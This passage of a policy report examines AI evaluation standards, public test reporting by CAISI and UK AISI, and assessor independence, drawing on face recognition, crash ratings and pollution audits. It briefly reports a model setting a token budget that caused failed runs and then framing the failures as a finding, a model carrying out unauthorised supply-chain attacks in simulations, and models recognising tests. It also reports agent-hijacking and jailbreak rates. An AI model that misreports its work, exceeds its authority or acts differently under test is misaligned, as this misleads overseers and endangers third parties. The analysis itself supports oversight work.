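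Testers can make scenarios more realistic and remove obvious clues, such as invented company names. They can also report how often a model mentioned a test, as the network recommends. This at least warns readers, but there is no accepted way to correct the score.

### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

Epoch AI has tested the validity of its benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives models work that its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and grades the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the work tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

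Each percentage is the share of the requirements for a human employee that the output met. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model has done two-thirds of the job, since the requirements it met may be the easier ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from the previous round in which GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

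Benchmark scores can differ from performance at work because benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Many are also designed to measure progress over earlier models, not to compare a model with a person. Work at Epoch requires models to find the relevant background and decide what matters, which is harder to grade automatically.

So a manager who used the index to choose between the two models for this kind of research would have missed a substantial difference. The index has weak validity for that purpose, though it may still be a good measure of what benchmarks have in common.

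The study is small, however. The October round had 11 tasks, so a single task on which one model scored 100% and the other 0% would move the gap by nine points. In that round the two models' predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%.

Another test of professional work also put the models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. The test's creators chose the fields where they expect leading models to be most valuable. Both results can be right, because neither set of tasks represents work in general.

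Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Laboratories that use AI judges therefore have good reason to follow the network's advice and check a sample of the judges' grades against human ones. A regular assessment could check its benchmarks in a similar way, by giving the same models a set of real tasks once a year to see whether they rank in the same order.

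### What a standard could fix now

The institutes agree on much of what a report should contain. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several points of agreement, including stating a test's purpose, describing the methods well enough for others to repeat it, and giving the uncertainty. The institutes haven't agreed on how flexible a report template should be, or on how much to disclose when details could help an attacker. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute favours openness about purpose and methods but would withhold dangerous tasks and ways around safeguards.

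A standard could turn the points of agreement into requirements, provided that it leaves out details that depend on current models.

| Part of a test | What a standard could fix now | What would soon be out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The model's version and provider, its safeguards, tools and budget, and the number of attempts | Particular budgets and numbers of attempts |
| Tasks | Rules for reviewing, protecting and replacing them | The tasks themselves |
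| Prompts | Separate tasks for tuning and for the final score, and a record of every change | The prompts that work best |
| Grading | The same grading for every model, and checks against human graders | The choice of AI judge |
| Statistics | How to calculate uncertainty and link an old scale to a new one | The models that connect the two scales |
| Cheating | What counts as cheating and how to score it | Ways of detecting it |
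| Awareness | A duty to report any sign of it | Ways of hiding that a test is a test |

The third joint exercise shows why a committee should avoid writing fixed numbers of attempts or tokens into a standard. For the two models in that exercise, five attempts per task reduced the uncertainty almost as much as ten, and scores stopped improving before 1 million tokens. But both were open-weight models that did poorly on the harder benchmark, and limits that suited them could hide what a stronger model can do. It would be better to require testers to show how the score changes with the budget and to stop only when the score levels off.

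This would be more expensive, and Axios reports that rising computing costs are already putting pressure on testers. The network has not decided what a laboratory should prioritise when it can't afford everything. A standard could let a laboratory stop testing earlier if it reports that the score was still rising.

Tests of agents are less ready for a standard. The July document doesn't cover them, nor does it cover tests of safeguards and of what models tend to do, trials with human participants, or the interpretation of results. The network plans to work on agents next. Until that work is done, a committee could require laboratories to describe their agent tests fully, but it would have little basis for telling them how to run one.

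## Regular public reporting: programmes that test and publish

A common format for test results is useful only if somebody keeps publishing results in it. No international standards body does this for frontier models, but two government institutes have started. CAISI reports on particular Chinese models, and UK AISI has published a survey of trends across the field. NIST's tests of face recognition software and Euro NCAP's crash ratings for cars have both run for more than 20 years, long enough to see what changed after publication began.

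### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five reports on Chinese models, the last of them with UK AISI.

| Chinese model | Published | Main comparison models | Tests | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
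| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek's models | 8 ability benchmarks and a censorship test | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 ability benchmarks and a cost comparison | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 ability benchmarks and tests of safeguards and agent security | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
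| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the leading American models | A hacking benchmark and a simulated network | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the leading American models |

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered the most topics. It found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones most in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

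In December the summary of CAISI's evaluation described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and maths. The evaluation's table of scores is less clear-cut. The two models tied at 40% on one hacking benchmark, but Kimi was 14 points ahead on the other, and it beat GPT-5 on one of the two maths tests.

CAISI compared its own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which it combined using item response theory, V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't drop any that favoured DeepSeek.

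CAISI describes the limits of its testing most carefully in its GLM-5.2 report. It found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on the model, but the model never refused to help in ten tasks on developing software exploits. CAISI warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these tests show only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompts. Results might also differ on Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not use.

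*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is shorter and covers only hacking. It describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The two institutes also based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

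On that benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Six days earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark. The institutes don't explain the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores, which is about a third of the gap between the two Chinese models. A regular series would need a rule for correcting old scores and stating what had changed.

### Objections to CAISI's choices

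One objection is that outsiders can't check the private tests, which have a large effect on the results. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, GPT-5.5 led by an average of 4 percentage points on six of the nine benchmarks and by about 35 points on the other three. Two of those three were not public. One was CAISI's own programming test, and the other was the only test listed for abstract reasoning, which is one of five fields that count equally towards the overall score.

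Keeping tests private guards against leaks, however, and public tests support part of CAISI's conclusion. The third benchmark with a large gap uses public hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. On a different public hacking benchmark, GLM-5.2 got about half GPT-5.5's score. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag in hacking is therefore well supported, but the eight-month figure for overall ability depends more on tests that only CAISI and its partners can inspect.

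CAISI's choice of models for cost comparisons is also open to question. In September 2025, it said that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, based on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average at a similar level of performance. In May 2026, it explained its selection in more detail. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

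Comparing the prices of models with similar abilities makes sense, and the second result shows that CAISI was willing to publish a conclusion that favoured DeepSeek. But the method counts only tasks that both models solved. Suppose two models each cost $1 per attempt, and one solves 80% of the tasks and the other 40%. The method would show them as equally expensive, yet a user pays $1.25 per solved task for the first and $2.50 for the second. CAISI could also publish the cost per solved task.

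The most serious objection is that CAISI writes full reports only about China's models. It does so because the US government, in its AI Action Plan, told it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the first report made it clear that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes a Republican congressman who hoped the report would win more support from both parties for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices.

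The reports name American models and give their scores, so readers can see where a Chinese model does better, but the American models are there mainly for comparison. CAISI describes what GLM-5.2's safeguards fail to stop in a 21-page report, and it has not published a comparable report on any American model since it took its present form in 2025.

CAISI has also changed what it reports. In December 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Those figures were not comparable with September's, because CAISI had expanded the set of questions. The three reports from 2026 contain no such results, so readers can't tell whether newer models are more or less censored. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained about the omission in a letter to the Commerce Department in August.

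### Reports on American models

US AISI published two such reports in 2024, before it became CAISI. The first, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, came out in November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on tests of OpenAI's o1 in biology, hacking and software development. A joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 that autumn doesn't really count as a third, since NIST said its purpose was to learn how to test jointly, not to produce new results about the model.

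NIST's list of the centre's news up to December 2026 includes no later report devoted to an American model. Testing has evidently continued, because OpenAI credits CAISI's work with improvements to its systems, but the public doesn't see the results.

Britain has published more. UK AISI has issued separate evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and some of the findings are unflattering. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An institute that depends on voluntary cooperation can therefore at least sometimes publish unfavourable findings about a named American model.

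Other governments differ in whether they name the models they test. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, has tested models in batches since 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes its finding that one reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack, but CAICT identified the model only as "domestic". These few cases suggest that governments find it easier to name another country's models than their own.

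### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of results from more than 30 models. It is meant to show general trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Its graphs show the best result so far at each date. In late 2023, for example, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

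Leaving out model names makes some findings hard to use. The institute found ways to get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting past one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of another model released six months earlier, but the report identifies them only as models A and B. A government can learn from this that strong safeguards are possible, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers can't use it to find out which one has them.

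UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that before December 2025 the institute had shared its results mainly with government and the companies themselves. There are good reasons to publish combined results without ranking companies. Companies may be more willing to give access if they won't be ranked, and combined results reveal less about any one product's weaknesses.

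The institute said it aimed to publish "regular editions", without giving dates. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said the report was "becoming a regular publication". By late November 2026 there was only one edition, which would be consistent with an annual report. So far, though, the institute's occasional evaluations of single models have kept the public better informed.

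### Face recognition: named results since 2000

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000 and has accepted new programs continuously since 2017. Developers send NIST a compiled program, which it runs on its own computers with photographs the developers never see. Taking part is free and voluntary.

In one NIST test, a program judges whether two photographs show the same person. It gives each pair a similarity score, and the user sets the threshold score for a match. With a lower threshold, the program misses fewer true matches but wrongly accepts more pairs of strangers. To compare programs fairly, NIST sets each one's threshold so that it wrongly accepts, for example, one pair of strangers in a million. It then compares how many true matches the programs miss and publishes the results under the developers' names. NIST also limits how often a developer can submit a program, which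 makes it harder to tune one to the test by trial and error.

In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a large collection of photographs, down from 4% in 2014. NIST attributed the improvement largely to deep neural networks. These networks were also greatly improving other kinds of image recognition at the time, so most of the gain would probably have happened without NIST's tests. Competition for a good ranking may have sped it up, but there is no comparable industry without such tests against which to measure the effect.

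In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST compared 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers. Many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, but others had much smaller differences. No single developer could have produced this comparison. Naming the developers made the report far more useful to buyers, because a police force or border agency could then ask a supplier about its own figures.

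NIST is now extending the approach. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Face recognition is easier to test than a frontier model. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, whereas experts may disagree about whether a model's advice would help a novice make a weapon. Face recognition programs are also small enough to hand over to NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, so CAISI sent its questions to their models through online services, where a developer could in principle record them. It could run the Chinese models on its own servers because anyone can download them. NIST's older arrangement therefore works quite well for open-weight models but badly for the leading closed ones. Amazon raised a similar problem when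 it kept its Rekognition service out of the 2019 comparison, saying that NIST's test didn't suit a cloud service.

### Euro NCAP: ratings that manufacturers opposed

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first crash ratings in February 1997. Its members are governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. In the main test at the time, 40% of the car's front hit a deformable barrier at 64 km/h. Instruments in crash-test dummies measured the forces on the head, chest and legs, and Euro NCAP converted these measurements into star ratings.

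None of the seven small cars in the first group earned four stars. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Manufacturers objected that the criteria were too severe for any car ever to earn four stars. The Volvo S40 earned four in July 1997, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five.

Researchers have since compared the star ratings with injuries in real accidents. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found in 2002 that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. In 2010, Lie, Tingvall and Anders Kullgren estimated that the risk of death was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 32 percentage points.

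These studies show that the ratings measure something real, but not that publishing them made cars safer. From October 1998, EU law also required new types of car to pass front and side crash tests. But the legal front test was at 56 km/h, while Euro NCAP's was at 64 km/h, which involves about 1.3 times as much energy because crash energy rises with the square of speed. A manufacturer that only wanted to satisfy the law had no need to do well at the higher speed. The ratings therefore probably caused a good part of the improvement, though nobody can separate their effect exactly from those of the law and better engineering.

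Euro NCAP also rated how well a car protected pedestrians. For years it published this rating separately, and manufacturers improved pedestrian protection much more slowly than protection for the people inside. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of a single overall rating, so a car that protected pedestrians poorly could no longer earn the top score.

Car buyers want to survive a crash, so they reward manufacturers for protecting the people inside. Most people at risk from an AI-assisted biological attack are more like pedestrians, who are endangered by a product someone else bought. Some customers also prefer a model that refuses less. Published ratings of dangerous abilities would therefore create weaker market pressure than crash ratings did, unless governments or large buyers also acted on them.

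Euro NCAP can also buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the manufacturer's permission, but a laboratory that buys access to a closed model gets the public product with its filters. To measure the full abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't buy. A car also can't recognise a test and behave differently in it, as a model might.

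Neither programme is run by a standards body. ISO and IEC publish a standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795, but NIST runs the face recognition tests and names the developers in its results. Euro NCAP writes its own test procedures. The two programmes show that regular publication can work, but they offer little evidence that a body like ISO should publish the results.

### Fixed dates or every release

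"Regular" can mean on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, or whenever a developer releases a model. CAISI's five reports follow neither pattern, and the gaps between them ranged from six days to more than four months.

The argument for testing at each release is that people need the results when they start using a model. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can't take the weights back after releasing them. The Kimi K3 assessment came out one week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights, so defenders had a little warning.

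A release also creates a deadline. A company in a hurry to launch will press its staff and outside testers to finish, and they may skip slower tests or accept poor elicitation. Developers could also avoid assessment by describing a new model as an update.

Even a fast assessment may not stay current for long. CAISI (2026) finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release and published the report nine days later. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four weeks after that.

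Fixed dates let testers plan their work and compare all the leading models under the same conditions. They also let testers retest older models with better tools. UK AISI has found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move, so an old score may be too low. Retests can also apply higher standards. Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when its basic design was much the same, because the tests had become more demanding.

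The drawback of quarterly reports is delay. If companies release models evenly through the year, the next report comes out about six weeks after a model's release on average, and sometimes three months after. Companies could lengthen the delay by launching just after the cut-off date.

Neither trigger works well for models that a company uses internally before release. Such a model can already write the company's code, help train its successor or become a target for theft. If testers look only at public releases, a company could use its most capable model for months without an assessment. Strict testing before release might encourage companies to keep more models internal.

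A quarterly report could cover these models too, for example any that staff had used for more than a month and that was clearly more capable than the company's public ones. Each report would have to serve as evidence about models trained after it, so it would need a safety margin. The Trends Report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 1.3 in three months and 2.8 in a year. If the doubling time were four months, the factors would be 1.7 and 8. UK AISI has since reported that the pace has increased, which makes annual reporting on hacking hard to defend.

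The best schedule would combine a short set of automated tests at each release with a fuller report, published every quarter, that covers internal models. If progress became much faster, a quarter would be too long to wait, and testers would have to report after each jump in ability instead of on fixed dates.

### What publication could reveal to attackers

A public report can help an attacker choose a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than American models. But anyone can download GLM-5.2 and try it, so CAISI revealed little that an attacker couldn't discover in an afternoon. Governments, hospitals and companies that need to prepare would find it much harder to run their own tests.

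The balance is different for closed models. Their developers can fix a weakness, so publishing it too early gives attackers a chance to exploit it before the fix. Security researchers usually tell the developer about a software flaw first and publish it after a fixed period, and UK AISI has worked on adapting this practice to AI safeguards. The delay needs a limit, because otherwise a developer could keep a bad result secret by never fixing the problem.

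How much detail to publish depends on what each kind of information would let someone do.

| Information | How someone could misuse it | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score for an ability such as hacking | To choose the most capable model | Publish it with the model's name |
| How often safeguards fail | To choose the least protected product | Tell the developer first, then publish after a fixed period |
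| Test tasks | To train a model for the test or, in biology, to learn a dangerous method | Publish harmless tasks after replacing them, and keep dangerous ones secret |
| Working jailbreaks and full records of successful attacks | To repeat the attack | Share them only with the developer and the authorities that need them |

Programmes could still publish useful results under these rules. The Trends Report withholds the details of its high-risk tasks but gives results for biology and chemistry. It reports, for instance, that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment when they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. A government can see from that figure that the problem is real, and publishing it does not reveal the plan.

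Secrecy can also hide results that are merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell when it does. In the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both institutes examined biological abilities but published only the American findings, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Readers at least learned that British results existed. A publisher could ensure that readers always know about unpublished results by listing every test before running any, then marking each result as published, delayed or withheld, with a general reason.

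## Independence: who pays, who grants access and who can withhold results

A tester can announce its tests in advance and publish every result only if nobody else can stop it, and AI developers often can. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers can strongly influence what outside evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish.

An assessor's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who gives it access to the model, and who can block or edit what it publishes.

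| Source of the assessment | Chooses the assessor | Pays | Grants access before release | Can block or edit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contracted evaluator | Developer | Developer or charitable donors | Developer | Often the developer, depending on the contract |
| UK AISI | British government | Taxpayers | Developer | British government |
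| CAISSI | US government | Taxpayers | Developer | US government |
| ISO programme | Developer, from a list of accredited laboratories | Developer | Developer | ISO, under rules set by its members |

The last row is hypothetical and is based on the assumption that ISO would follow the usual practice in certification. The developer controls access in every row. The main exception is a model whose weights are already public.

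Aviation shows the danger of leaving all four powers with the company. Brundage and colleagues recount that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, through employees acting for the American regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees said they felt undue pressure from management. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Congress then limited self-certification.

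### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the regulator. The auditors need certification and relevant degrees, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost up to 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably skipped some readings.

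Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
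- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to about 6%. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants emitted too much particulate matter, when 59% did.

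Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This matters for an ISO programme because accreditation can show that a laboratory is competent without removing its reasons to please a client.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

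Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are few assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier models. Their organisations specialise, so a draw for a biology test might have only two or three organisations to choose from.

Repeat tests would carry over better to AI models, but accuracy would have to be judged differently, because a laboratory whose result differs from the others may be better at eliciting a model's abilities. A scheme could reduce a laboratory's pay for missing an ability that the repeat test found. It could also require a record of each successful attempt, to discourage laboratories from exaggerating what a model can do.

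The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could act on an honest report by fining a plant or cutting off its electricity. Honest reports about AI models would change developers' behaviour less if nobody acted on them.

### Paid trust seals

The law required Gujarat's plants to have an audit, but when certification is voluntary, the companies that apply may be the ones with the most to hide.

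Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied seals that websites bought to reassure visitors. The best-known seller, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year. Edelman assessed the sites' trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and checked downloads for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

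Edelman attributes the finding to adverse selection, in which bad sites have more reason to buy a seal and a lax certifier lets them. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), also reports the finding. TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes. SiteAdvisor's tests also didn't match TRUSTe's rules, which dealt with privacy and allowed a site to send a great deal of email. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

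BBBOnLine, a competing privacy seal program, also charged for certification but examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 sites in the data (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. Charging applicants therefore doesn't always make a certificate worthless. But BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed to new applicants.

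An AI certificate that was easy to get could attract careless developers. Publishing scores would reduce this risk because weak results would be visible, but only if developers couldn't choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators, each with a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the developer could then publish only a report that missed it.

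### What outsiders can learn without special access

Anyone can use a closed model's public interface to measure how well the product does a task, how often it refuses and whether known jailbreaks work, and can repeat the tests later to see whether the product has changed. But the product's filters can block answers the model would otherwise give, and outsiders can't test models that the developer uses only internally or check that the developer ran its own tests as described.

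Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the assessor can examine | Example of a question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the assessor's prompts | Will the product help with a cyberattack? |
| Grey-box | Also some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning | Did the model suspect a test? |
| White-box | Also the weights and everything the model computes | Does the model have a hidden ability? |
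| Outside-the-box | Training data, internal documents and versions with few refusals | Did the developer leave out an unfavourable test? |

In January 2026 most evaluators still had only black-box access. Evaluators given access before a launch rarely got more than a few weeks, and sometimes got only days. Some also ran into practical problems, such as tight limits on the number of prompts or a model that the developer updated halfway through the tests.

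Special access can also spoil a test. An attacker might split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether the company would notice, a tester needs ordinary accounts that the company doesn't know are being used for testing. Using them this way may break the terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith.

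Evaluators who depend on a developer for access to its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. Paying them from a central pool would not remove this pressure. Software can solve the narrower problem of confidentiality by letting a tester run questions on a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

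### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposal for making deeper access routine. Auditors would check developers' claims about safety and security, and compare their systems and practices with relevant standards, using information that the public can't see. It has eight design principles:

- cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI
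- examine the whole organisation
- state how much confidence the audit justifies
- give auditors deep access under secure conditions
- keep the findings up to date as systems change
- use independent experts and disclose conflicts of interest
- use rigorous methods that another auditor could repeat
- report the scope, conclusions and reasoning clearly.

Brundage and colleagues want to examine the organisation because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company. The public model may be well controlled while staff use a riskier one internally. The developer may relax a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in small steps as an agent. Safeguards on a product help little if thieves can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server.

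An ISO/IEC 42001 audit also covers the company, but its auditors don't have to repeat the developer's tests. Under this proposal, auditors would repeat a sample of those tests at the second of four assurance levels and above.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment |
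| 2: moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

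The levels differ in how far readers have to trust the company. At level 1, auditors take most of its statements at face value, while at level 4 they assume it may be trying hard to cheat, as a country might under an arms control treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote.

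Level 1 audits of one system from each of six developers every quarter would cost between $7 million and $14 million a year, according to one estimate presented as very uncertain. UK AISI's annual funding is £66 million, so money looks like a smaller obstacle than access or the shortage of experts.

It isn't settled who should pay for assessments. Insurers are one possibility, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The money could also come from a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. The results of the Gujarat audit experiment support separating payment from the choice of auditor, but the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry would accept a levy.

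The proposal combines lessons from other industries with its authors' experience, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. They acknowledge the failures of private auditors. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting for it.

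Even so, they prefer private auditors under public supervision to government auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that private auditing avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. Events at CAISI this year support the argument about concentrated power.

### Political control of a government tester

Developers neither choose nor pay government testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside testers gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. It also wanted to be a "constructive partner" to developers. These two aims can conflict, since a partner may hesitate to publish something embarrassing.

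The conflict is sharper at CAISSI. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. CAISSI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but it is also supposed to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Other countries could reasonably ask whether it would publish a result that gave them grounds to regulate an American model.

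The US government can also change the centre's leaders and its rules on publication. In April 2026 it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna says many people believe hostility to Anthropic was the reason, but he offers no proof. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The letter calls his departure a resignation in one place and an ouster in another.

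In May the centre, then called CAISI, reached agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, later removed the announcement from its website, though The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that this didn't necessarily mean the end of the programme.

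An executive order on 2 June then directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

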